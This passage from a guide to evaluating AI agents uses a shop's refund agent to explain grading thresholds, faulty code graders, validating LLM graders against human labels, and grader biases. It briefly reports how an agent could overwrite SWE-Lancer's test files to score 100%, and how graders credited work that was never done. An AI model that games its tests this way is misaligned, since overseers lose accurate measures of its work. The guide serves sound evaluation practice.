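If the threshold is 80, the trial passes. The agent could skip the identity check in every trial and still average 85. A trial can fail one check and still pass if that check's weight is no more than 100 minus the threshold, which is 20 points here.

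Raising the threshold to 90 would catch this trial, but it would also fail an agent that verified the customer and only forgot to say when the money would arrive. Both trials score 85, so no threshold on the total can separate them. The team could give the identity check a weight of more than 20, but it would be simpler to require the check for a pass.

Requiring a trial to pass every grader solves this problem but causes more good trials to fail. Suppose each of the five graders wrongly fails 2% of good trials, and their mistakes are independent. A good trial then has a 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, chance of passing all five. Even a perfect agent would probably miss a 97% threshold.

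A hybrid suits the kettle task better. The refund record and the identity check must both pass. The team then scores the other three checks out of 100, giving 50 points for following the policy, 30 for saying what happens next and 20 for length, and sets the threshold at 70. An agent whose only fault is taking twelve turns scores 80 and passes. One whose only fault is misstating the policy scores 50 and fails, and one that skips the identity check fails whatever its score.

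The choice of grader can change which agent looks best. Cao and colleagues applied required checks to τ-bench results and compared how often each model succeeded in all four trials of a task. Across the models and the two kinds of task, the rates ranged from 18% to 58% without the checks and from 2% to 24% with them. The checks also changed the order of the models.

Partial credit is still useful during development. Anthropic points out that a support agent that understands the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The team can log the score for each check to see whether a new version is better than the last, and use the hybrid rule to decide whether the trial passes.

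### When code rejects good work

Code graders give consistent verdicts, but they can make the same mistake every time. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers report that a different agent harness raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and that correcting the grading and tasks raised it to 95%. The new harness was not better for every model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored 42% with it and 51% with the original on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

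The grading fault came from a sensible attempt to allow for rounding and random variation. The developers had run each task by hand three times and accepted answers within a range based on their results. On some tasks the results never varied, so the grader penalised tiny differences. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some task descriptions could also reasonably be read in more than one way. After checking by hand, the developers marked the model's answers to eight tasks as correct. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

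Nobody noticed most of these problems when the best agents scored around 20%. Suppose the grader rejects every answer on 8 of 100 tasks. An agent that can do 20% of the tasks will fail about 82, and the grader will be at fault in about two of them. An agent that can do 95% will fail about 13, and the grader will be at fault in about eight. As the refund agent improves, the team should be quicker to suspect the grader when the agent fails a task.

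A grader can also contradict the task. According to Anthropic, METR found several tasks in its benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, and models that ignored the stated goal did better. The shop could make the same mistake with its $100 limit if its grading code accepted only refunds below $100, which would fail a correct refund of exactly $100.

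METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a wider revision, in which METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53. It usually did so because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors.

SWE-bench Verified had similar faults even though experts had already screened it. Agents read a description of a software issue and change the code, and tests that they can't see decide whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

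- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

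These percentages apply only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model struggled with them. The faulty ones make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. In METR's own small check, the tests rejected valid solutions on only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because faulty tasks are likely to be concentrated among those that capable models keep failing.

Faulty tests can also favour a model whose training data included the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes, so its success reflected its training data more than its programming skill.

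Graders can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. As a result, one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

### When code accepts bad work

Zhu and colleagues also found many graders that were too lenient. They examined ten widely used benchmarks for agents, and seven had flaws that could make the result of a test differ from whether the agent had done the task. These are some of the errors they measured, including one in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that they examined separately:

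| Benchmark | What the grader accepted | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | No action at all, on tasks where the right response was to refuse | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Results from test files that the agent could overwrite | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Code tested on different numbers, but not on different data shapes or memory layouts | About 31 percentage points too high |
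| CVE-Bench | Any database log containing a certain attack command, whether or not the command ran | 32.5 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Answers padded with irrelevant text, and empty replies that a language model marked as correct | 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points too high |

The τ-bench result is the most relevant to the shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wanted something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that didn't allow changes. The grader checked that the database stayed the same. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which got 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks had this flaw, so the size of the error depended on the mix of tasks.

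The SWE-Lancer case shows why an agent must not have access to its own grader. The test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent didn't need the password to replace them with a test that always passed. In the shop, the refund agent should not be able to edit the expected refund records or the log that the identity grader reads.

A grader can also work as designed and still set a lower standard than the people who use the results. In a METR study, maintainers reviewed code changes by AI agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their reviews. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so better instructions or a second try might have solved many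 of these problems.

### Checking a grader before use

The team should first give the grader the task's reference solution, which must pass. For the kettle task, an engineer can carry out the correct steps by hand and run the grader on the result. It also helps to prepare a second valid solution that takes a different route, such as checking identity at the start of the conversation instead of the end. If only one passes, the person who wrote the grader has probably made one of their own habits a requirement. The team also has to run this check on its own set-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses only the 484 of 500 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure.

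Next, the team should submit an empty answer or run an agent that does nothing. Either one must fail. The shop's draft graders would give the silent agent 100% in the identity and adversarial rows, as they would an agent that refuses every refund, and 50% in the correct-refund row.

For the identity row, the team can fix this by requiring each trial to include a refund with an identity check before it. For tasks where the agent should refuse, the code can also require the agent to look up the order and reply to the customer. A language model can then judge whether the reply declines the request, since the code might accept a reply like "one moment, please".

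The team can then introduce errors into the reference solution, one at a time. If an engineer deletes the identity check, changes $60 to $66 or refunds the customer's other kettle, the grader for that fault should fail the trial. These near misses are harder to catch than an empty answer and more like the mistakes a capable agent would make.

Finally, someone has to read transcripts alongside the grader's verdicts. Anthropic does this regularly and doesn't take scores at face value until someone has looked at the details. A failure should seem fair, meaning the reader can see what the agent did wrong.

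Reading only the transcripts of failed trials will never reveal bad work that passed. OpenAI looked at tasks its model kept failing and found tests that rejected good solutions. METR looked mostly at solutions that had passed and found many that weren't good enough. The payments lead could read every failed trial in the first run and 30 that passed, starting with any where the agent took an unusual route.

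## Checking a model-based grader against human labels

Two rows of the shop's matrix, faithful explanations and clear explanations, depend on a language model's verdicts. Reference solutions and deliberate errors can show that such a grader works on a few prepared cases, but not how often it is wrong about the agent's real conversations. To find that out, the team has to compare the grader's verdicts with people's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this check, on a representative sample, wherever evaluators automate scoring. The procedure has six steps:

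1. Draw real outputs from the agent, including extra ones that are likely to be failures.
2. Have two people label each output good or bad, without seeing each other's labels or the grader's verdicts.
3. Discuss the disagreements and settle the criteria.
4. Write the grader's instructions and tune them on one part of the labelled outputs.
5. Measure the grader once on the part that nobody used for tuning.
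6. Repeat the check when the grader, the criteria or the agent changes.

### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

Suppose the team has human labels for 200 explanations, 180 good and 20 bad. The grader fails 8 of the bad ones and 4 of the good ones.

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled it bad | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| People labelled it good | 4 | 176 | 180 |
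| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Four measures describe this result:

- Raw agreement = outputs on which the grader and the people agree / all outputs = (8 + 176) / 200 = 92%.
- Catch rate = bad outputs that the grader fails / all bad outputs = 8 / 20 = 40%. Papers often call this the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity.
- False-alarm rate = good outputs that the grader fails / all good outputs = 4 / 180 = 2.2%. Papers often call this the false positive rate.
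- Cohen's kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.46.

Chance agreement is how often people and the grader would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. People label 10% of the outputs bad and the grader fails 6%. By chance, both would reject 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6% of outputs and both would accept 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6%, so chance agreement is 85.2%.

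The grader agrees with people on 92% of the explanations but misses 12 of the 20 bad ones. When failures are rare, raw agreement mostly reflects the good outputs. A program that passed every explanation would still agree with people 90% of the time. The grader's errors also matter for the release, because its pass rate of 94% clears the row's threshold of 92%, while the pass rate from the human labels is 90%, which doesn't.

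Kappa is more informative, since the program that passes everything would score 0. But a kappa of 0.46 doesn't show which kind of mistake the grader makes. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025) describes a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 as substantial agreement, so this grader would qualify. Yan also recommends measuring recall on the failures, which would show the problem.

Kappa also changes with the share of bad outputs. If the grader kept the same two error rates but only 1% of explanations were bad, raw agreement would rise to 97% and kappa would fall to 0.21.

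### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

A team choosing between several graders may want a single number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for a measure based on Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

- Youden's J = catch rate − false-alarm rate
- Balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

For the refund grader, J is 0.40 − 0.022 = 0.378 and balanced accuracy is 0.689. The program that passes everything has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The share of bad outputs doesn't affect either measure, because the catch rate uses only bad outputs and the false-alarm rate uses only good ones.

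The case for J comes from what happens when a team compares two versions of an agent. If a share x of the outputs is truly bad, the grader will on average fail a share y:

y = catch rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

The difference between two versions' reported shares is J times the difference between their true shares. Suppose the old version gives bad explanations 10% of the time and the new one 5%. With the refund grader, the reported shares would be about 6.0% and 4.1%, so an improvement of five percentage points would look like 1.9 points.

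Collot and colleagues give a case in which the grader with the lower J has the higher accuracy, their term for raw agreement. Of 1,000 outputs, 83 violated a policy. Grader A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while grader B caught 47 and raised 69. Grader B had higher accuracy than grader A (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81).

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75% of these, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five models, compared with 68% for accuracy. However, the simulation drew both error rates at random from 0% to 100%, so about half of its graders were worse than guessing. A real team would choose among better graders, so the advantage of balanced accuracy might be different.

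J also leaves out random variation. In another of their cases, 20% of outputs are violations. One grader catches 25% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and the other catches 20% with no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first grader, at 0.61 against 0.60. But its false alarms add noise, so by a standard calculation, detecting the same small difference between two versions would take about a third more outputs with the first grader than with the second.

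Balanced accuracy also gives both error rates equal weight. The shop may not want that, because a missed false statement about the policy can cost a customer money, while staff can clear up a false alarm in a few minutes. The team could use balanced accuracy to compare candidate graders but set separate limits for the one it adopts, such as a catch rate of at least 85% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5% (both illustrative). Collot and colleagues likewise advise looking at both rates and the underlying counts.

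### Choosing and labelling the outputs

Twenty bad outputs are too few to measure a catch rate well. With 8 of 20 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Yan recommends at least 50 to 100 failures in a set of 200 or more. If 10% of the agent's explanations are bad, the team would have to read about 500 random conversations to find 50 failures, so it makes sense to look where failures are more common.

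Yan gets extra failures by running the same tasks with a smaller, weaker model, which makes natural mistakes. In Yan's experience, asking a strong model to write bad answers works less well because the errors tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle. The shop could also use conversations from earlier versions of its agent, or ones where the customer had to ask the same question twice.

Yan also suggests running the grader on unlabelled outputs and having people label the ones it fails. This finds failures quickly but can badly distort the catch rate. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 100 bad explanations, and the refund grader catches 40 of them and raises 20 false alarms. The team labels all 60 conversations that the grader failed and a random 60 of the 940 that it passed. Those 60 passes will contain about four bad explanations, so the grader seems to have caught 40 out of 44, or 91%,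 when its true catch rate is 40%. To correct this, the team can count each labelled pass about 16 times, since it stands for 940 / 60 conversations, but it is simpler to find the extra failures without using the grader.

The two labellers should see the same material as the grader, in this case the conversation and the refund policy. If they also know that the customer complained the next day, some of their disagreements with the grader will come from that extra knowledge. They should choose between good and bad instead of scoring from 1 to 5, because Yan finds that people can't consistently tell a 3 from a 4.

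Short labelling sessions also help. Yan reports that tired annotators can miss up to half of the defects after hundreds of samples. If the labellers miss a bad explanation that the grader catches, the comparison will count it as a false alarm, so someone should reread the cases where the two disagree.

### Criteria that change as people read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people struggled to write their criteria first and then apply them. The researchers watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria, collects good and bad grades from the user, and looks for automatic graders that match those grades. The practitioners used it to check a language model that picked out entity names in 100 tweets.

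Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another saw the model turn the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike" in some outputs but not others, and had to rethink the rule on hashtags. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them decide what the criteria should be.

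The study was small, and each session was about an hour's work on a task the researchers had chosen. People who have handled refunds for years may change their minds less. Even so, Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a guide for software teams, gives an example close to the shop's. A support agent passes refund requests to a person exactly as the policy requires, and the team doesn't realise that the process frustrates customers until it reads a few conversations. The guide recommends that reviewers read some examples before anyone writes a detailed rubric, because a checklist can distract them from problems it doesn't list.

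Criteria drift can also lower the standard. Changing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may excuse a model that can't meet the rule. The head of customer support should therefore record each change and the reason for it, and have the labellers relabel the earlier outputs it affects. One participant in the study twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which shows why relabelling matters.

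The shop can allow for drift and still fix its criteria in advance. The labellers read 20 or 30 conversations with no detailed rubric, then agree on the criteria, label the full set and revise where necessary. The criteria stay fixed once the team runs the final measurement, and any new kind of fault noticed after that goes into the next version.

### When experts disagree

Two experts can disagree for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason:

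| Why the experts disagree | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| One of them missed something | Correct the label |
| They had different information | Give both of them, and the grader, the same information and label the output again |
| The criterion or the policy is vague | Have the row's owner decide, write down the rule with an example, and relabel similar outputs |
| Both verdicts are reasonable | Record that, and decide in advance how the row will count such cases |
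| They want different things from the agent | Ask the operations director to decide |

A majority vote would produce a label in all five cases but would hide the reason for the disagreement. *AI Evals* recommends having one domain expert make the final decision on quality, which saves time and keeps the labels consistent. The shop can give that role to the head of customer support and still have a second person label the outputs, since one person labeling alone may never notice that a rule is vague.

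The team should keep the labels from before the discussion, because they show how well people agree on their own. Yan often sees kappas as low as 0.2 to 0.3 between human annotators and argues that a grader should be judged against that standard, not against perfection. That comparison is fair, but a kappa that low also suggests that the criterion isn't ready to support a threshold.

Sometimes even one careful person can't settle on a single label. Suppose the policy gives refunds on "unopened" headphones, and a customer has cut the outer seal but not the inner bag. The agent tells her she can't have a refund. An expert may consider both "good" and "bad" reasonable labels for that reply. If the form allows only one, the expert might choose "bad" when in doubt, while the grader outputs "good". They will seem to disagree even though both would accept either label.

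*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such cases affect the choice of a grader. It compares the usual method, in which raters pick one label, with one in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes selected a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one the second method selected.

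That figure is better read as a warning than as a typical loss. According to the preprint, Guerdan and colleagues had only single labels from the human raters, so they simulated the other acceptable labels by varying how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The loss in a real project depends on how many cases are ambiguous and how people and the grader resolve them.

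They first recommend defining a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. A team that already has single labels can collect both kinds for a small subset of outputs. In their experiments, 100 outputs were enough to recover most of the benefit.

The shop could add the label "either is reasonable" and calculate the two error rates on the clear cases only. It should also report the number of unclear cases, because leaving out the hardest ones makes the grader look better. The head of customer support might count the unclear cases as failures in the row itself, because a customer may have lost a refund she was due. For the headphones, rewriting the policy would be better still.

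### Writing criteria that a model can apply

Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) describes how vague grading instructions can fail. One language model writes code for a product it doesn't know well, and another grades the code on whether it "uses the SDK correctly" (the SDK is the product's kit of developer tools). The grading model probably has the same gaps in its knowledge as the coding model, so it accepts the same mistakes. The result is "great scores, broken code". Microsoft doesn't measure how often this happens, but models will have similar gaps for any product whose rules were not in their training data.

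A refund policy is a good example. Many shops count the return period from the day of purchase. If this shop counts it from delivery and nobody tells the grader, the grader may accept an agent that wrongly turns customers away. "The explanation is accurate" is therefore a poor criterion. The team could write something like this:

| Part of the criterion | Instruction to the grader |
|---|---|
| Facts to use | The full refund policy. The return period starts on the day of delivery. This order arrived 11 days ago. |
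| Pass | Every statement about refunds matches the policy, and the agent mentions any condition that changes this customer's result. |
| Fail | A statement contradicts the policy, or the agent leaves out a condition that changes this customer's result. |
| Skip | The agent made no statement about refunds and had no reason to make one. |
| Unknown | The grader would need information that it doesn't have. |

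"Skip" and "unknown" have different purposes. Microsoft recommends a skip condition for cases where a verdict would be meaningless, and warns against using it for cases that are merely hard. An "unknown" means that the criterion applies but the evidence is missing, so a person should read the conversation. If nobody does, the team should count an "unknown" on a bad output as a miss. Otherwise, a grader could get an excellent catch rate by returning "unknown" on every difficult case.

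The table covers only whether the explanation is faithful to the policy, because the model grades tone and clarity in separate calls. Yan has never seen a grader work well when it scores five to ten qualities at once. When such a grader disagrees with people, it is hard to tell which quality caused the disagreement.

The grader shouldn't have to calculate anything, so the table includes the number of days since delivery. Microsoft's grading model couldn't reliably work out whether a project used the latest version of a piece of software, and it made arithmetic mistakes when adding up scores. Each problem gave the team a week of bad data. The team moved both jobs into code and left the model to judge one check at a time and give its evidence.

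When a grader gives inconsistent verdicts, Microsoft advises making the criterion more specific instead of switching to a more capable model. This is a sensible first step because rewording takes little effort. But no rewording fixed the problem with software versions, so a team should also be willing to change the method.

### Tuning the grader and measuring it once

*AI Evals* recommends labelling 100 to 200 outputs for each kind of failure and splitting them into three parts: 10% to 20% for examples that can go into the grader's instructions, 40% to 45% for tuning, and 40% to 45% for one final test. The tuning and test parts should each have 30 to 50 good outputs and 30 to 50 bad ones if possible. Yan suggests using 75% for tuning and 25% for the test. With 60 bad outputs, Yan's split would leave only about 15 for the test, so the split in *AI Evals* gives a better estimate of the catch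 rate. If the shop has 200 labelled outputs, half of them bad, it could use 20 as examples, 90 for tuning and 90 for the test.

Microsoft starts with five to ten outputs whose correct verdicts the team already knows. That is enough to find confusing instructions, but not to estimate an error rate. A grader that catches 70% of bad outputs still has a 17% chance of catching all of the first five bad outputs it sees. Microsoft also runs the grader several times on the same output, because a verdict that switches between pass and fail usually means the criterion is ambiguous.

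During tuning, the team reads every disagreement and decides whether to change the instructions or correct the human label. It then runs the grader on the test part and records both error rates. If the catch rate is too low, the team can go back to tuning, but it must label new outputs for the next test. Once the team has used the test part to adjust the instructions, those outputs can no longer show how the grader handles cases it wasn't tuned on.

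A grader can do well overall and still do badly on one kind of case. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a grader on 485 pairs of answers. It met their standard for choosing the better answer, but under the stricter of two sets of instructions, it matched the benchmark's label on only 58 of the 154 pairs about following precise instructions. The shop should likewise check whether its grader catches missing conditions as often as false statements. With only a few dozen bad outputs in the test, the figures for each kind of error will be rough, but a grader that catches 2 of 15 missing conditions clearly needs more work.

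Usami and colleagues treat a grader as the model together with its instructions, its settings, and the software that runs it and parses its verdicts. Changing any of these creates a new grader with unknown error rates. After such a change, the shop can check the new grader against its stored labels in a few minutes, as long as nobody has tuned the grader on them.

A new version of the agent needs new human labels, even if the grader stays the same. The old agent might have stated the wrong return period, which is easy to check against the policy. If the new one always gets the return period right but sometimes leaves out an exception for sale items, the grader's catch rate measured on the old agent's mistakes may be much too high for the new one.

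## How model-based graders go wrong

Human labels show the refund team how often its grader is wrong, but not why. The cause matters because each kind of error needs its own remedy. For example, showing the grader two answers in both orders deals with a preference for the first answer, but doesn't help a grader that can't answer the question.

### Position, length and self-preference

In the shop's two model-graded rows, the grader scores one conversation at a time. The team might also ask the grader which of two replies, from different versions of the agent, is better. Many graders then show position bias, a tendency to favour either the first or the second reply regardless of content.

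Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers labeled with human experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They compared each grader's verdicts with the labels, swapped the order of the answers, and had 17 of the graders judge the same items three to five times.

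When a grader sees every pair of answers in both orders, each position should win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that. But one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, and about 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two graders were also the most consistent in the study, with reliability scores of 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1 when they judged the same pairs again in the same order. Rerunning a grader therefore can't show that its verdicts are right, since a program that always chose the first answer would score a perfect 1.

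Position bias can also cancel out in the average. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only two percentage points on MT-Bench, but 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some changes favoured the first position and some the second, and a few were probably ordinary variation between runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar rate of 14.7% for the same model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The share of verdicts that change is therefore more useful to record than the average bias.

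That share tends to rise on harder questions. Across the 17 graders, it averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so those models might do better in normal use.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the cost, but grading a few hundred conversations still costs only dollars. A grader that picks from a list of labels, like the one for faithful explanations, may also be biased towards a certain position in the list. The team can shuffle the labels, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

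Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the grader's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. They warn that they used only one set of grading instructions. The answers they compared also differed in quality, so the effects of length and quality could offset each other.

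A more direct test is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing. When Yang and colleagues did this, their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The two studies used different graders and measures, but the second result is a good reason not to assume the problem has gone away. The refund team can add two polite, empty sentences to 50 stored explanations and count how many verdicts change.

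Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text written by the same model or a closely related one. Rao and Callison-Burch list it among the biases that earlier research found in graders, but neither they nor Norman and colleagues measure it in recent models. The shop can check for it by having people label outputs from two agents built on different companies' models, then comparing the grader's results with those labels. If the grader misses 40% of the bad explanations from the agent built on a related model and 15% of the other agent's (illustrative numbers), it would distort any comparison between the two. A grader from a third company is an easy precaution, but it needs the same check against human labels.

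### A misleading gap between agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement overstates how good graders are. For every grader on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A grader with 85% agreement, they write, has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts: the first answer, the second, or a tie.

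Chance agreement would explain only about seven points of the gap. With 85% agreement and chance agreement at one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.78.

Much of the rest probably comes from ties. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The paper doesn't give the share of ties, so the gap can't be split exactly, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people call 190 of 1,000 pairs a tie and divide the other 810 evenly between the two positions. The grader also divides its verdicts evenly, never calls a tie, and agrees with them on 85% of the 810.

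| Pairs counted | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 810 pairs with a winner | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| All 1,000 pairs | 69% | 40.5% | 0.48 |

Correcting for chance lowers the figure from 85% to 0.70, and including ties lowers it to 0.48. This explanation is consistent with the results on RewardBench, where every pair has a better answer and the average gap between raw agreement and kappa is only about 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels there, which gives a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement is 50%, close to the 0.90 the paper reports.

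For a given number of labels, balanced labels tend to lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues suggest the reverse. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to classify research papers, has an example with unbalanced labels. Two models agreed on 85% of the papers at one screening step, but kappa was only 0.46 because 77% of the papers passed. The agreement rate and kappa imply chance agreement of about 72%.

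The MT-Bench result is therefore a reason to check which cases an agreement figure leaves out. If the grader can't recognise a tie, it will find differences between two versions of the refund agent that people consider equally good. A team that took the result as proof that chance inflates every agreement figure by 35 points would be too pessimistic about its grader.

The paper ends with a five-step protocol for validating a grader:

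1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, next to raw agreement and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with the model's randomness setting at zero and no stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the grader repeats its verdicts almost perfectly, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

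The fourth step is needed because a grader can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked twentieth on JudgeBench. The shop will learn more from its own labelled conversations than from any public benchmark. The limit in the fifth step is generous. DeepSeek V3.2, with a position bias of 0.094, would pass even though one position won 59% of the time.

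### Errors that graders share

Graders tend to make the same mistakes, so taking the majority verdict of several of them helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If five graders were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time.

Yang and colleagues ran the same model several times on each item and estimated ρ, the correlation between the errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. They then predicted each panel's accuracy in three steps:

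1. Give each item its own probability q that a single vote on it is correct, because some items are harder than others.
2. Let q follow a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of one vote and s = 1/ρ − 1.
3. Average over all items the probability that most votes are correct.

As ρ rises, q moves towards 0 or 1. The votes on an item are then nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so taking a majority changes little. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.7, the formula gives 80.7% for a panel of five, so the four extra votes add less than one percentage point. The formula's predictions had a median error below one point, against eight or nine points for predictions that assumed independence.

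Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments with human labels. They also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which might be expected to make different mistakes because they return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

For each decision model, the researchers took the 12 errors it was most confident about from each of seven sets of items, 84 in total. The median verdict of the three language models matched 82 of Jev's 84 wrong answers and 73 of the Decider's. Individual verdicts matched 96% of Jev's errors and 87% of the Decider's. If the errors were independent, about half would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

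Some of these apparent errors could be due to doubtful human labels. In six of the seven sets, several people rated each item, and they were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 items that Jev got wrong. Doubtful labels are a less likely explanation in a separate sample from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of 12 items that Jev got wrong, yet the language models gave the same answer as Jev in 32 of 36 verdicts. If the errors were independent, about 10 verdicts would have matched Jev's.

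No panel was significantly more accurate than the best single grader on any set. The comparison favours the single grader, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. Even so, many of the errors would have remained however the votes were counted, because Jev and all three language models were wrong on the same judgments. This happened on 17% to 31% of the judgments in six of the seven sets with several rating levels, and on 64% in the seventh, a set of learners' essays.

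The refund team can measure this overlap before paying for a second grader. Suppose people have labelled 50 explanations as bad, and each of two graders misses 10 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about two. If they both miss eight, rejecting every explanation that either grader fails would catch only two more bad ones than the first grader alone, and would add the second grader's false alarms.

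A panel can still reduce random variation in verdicts between runs. To catch errors the graders share, the team needs a different kind of check, such as code that compares a promised amount with the refund record. The sample of conversations that people read should include some on which all the graders agreed, since agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right.

### Credit without evidence

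Some graders give an agent credit for work it never did. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 143 such cases while testing 42 models on 233 agent tasks. A language model scored all or part of 4,096 runs. Code then flagged 182 positive scores as suspicious, for example because the agent had written no file or used no tool. A second language model, from a different company, read each flagged run in full, and the score became zero if that model decided the evidence didn't support it.

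The 143 confirmed cases fell into five groups. "Local" models ran on the researchers' own hardware, while "hosted" ones ran on their developers' services.

| What the grader gave credit for | Local models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of room, with the task unfinished | 86 | 0 |
| The correct answer appeared in the grading instructions, not in the agent's work | 12 | 14 |
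| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but used no tool | 20 | 0 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 5 | 2 |
| The agent ran out of time | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 124 | 19 |

In one task, the agent had to save an answer about an author's cause of death in a file. It wrote the right answer inside what looked like a command to save a file but never created the file, and the grader gave it full marks. In another, the agent had to find anomalies in a table and reported that there were none. The grading instructions included the reference answer, which listed two anomalies, and the grader credited the agent with finding them.

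The 143 cases are 3.5% of the runs that a language model scored. But 124 of them came from the 12 local models, which were mostly weaker and had limited room for long tasks, so the errors made weak models look closer to strong ones than they were. The true number may also be higher, since the second model read only the runs that code had flagged. The audit covered only positive scores, so it couldn't find good work that the grader had wrongly failed.

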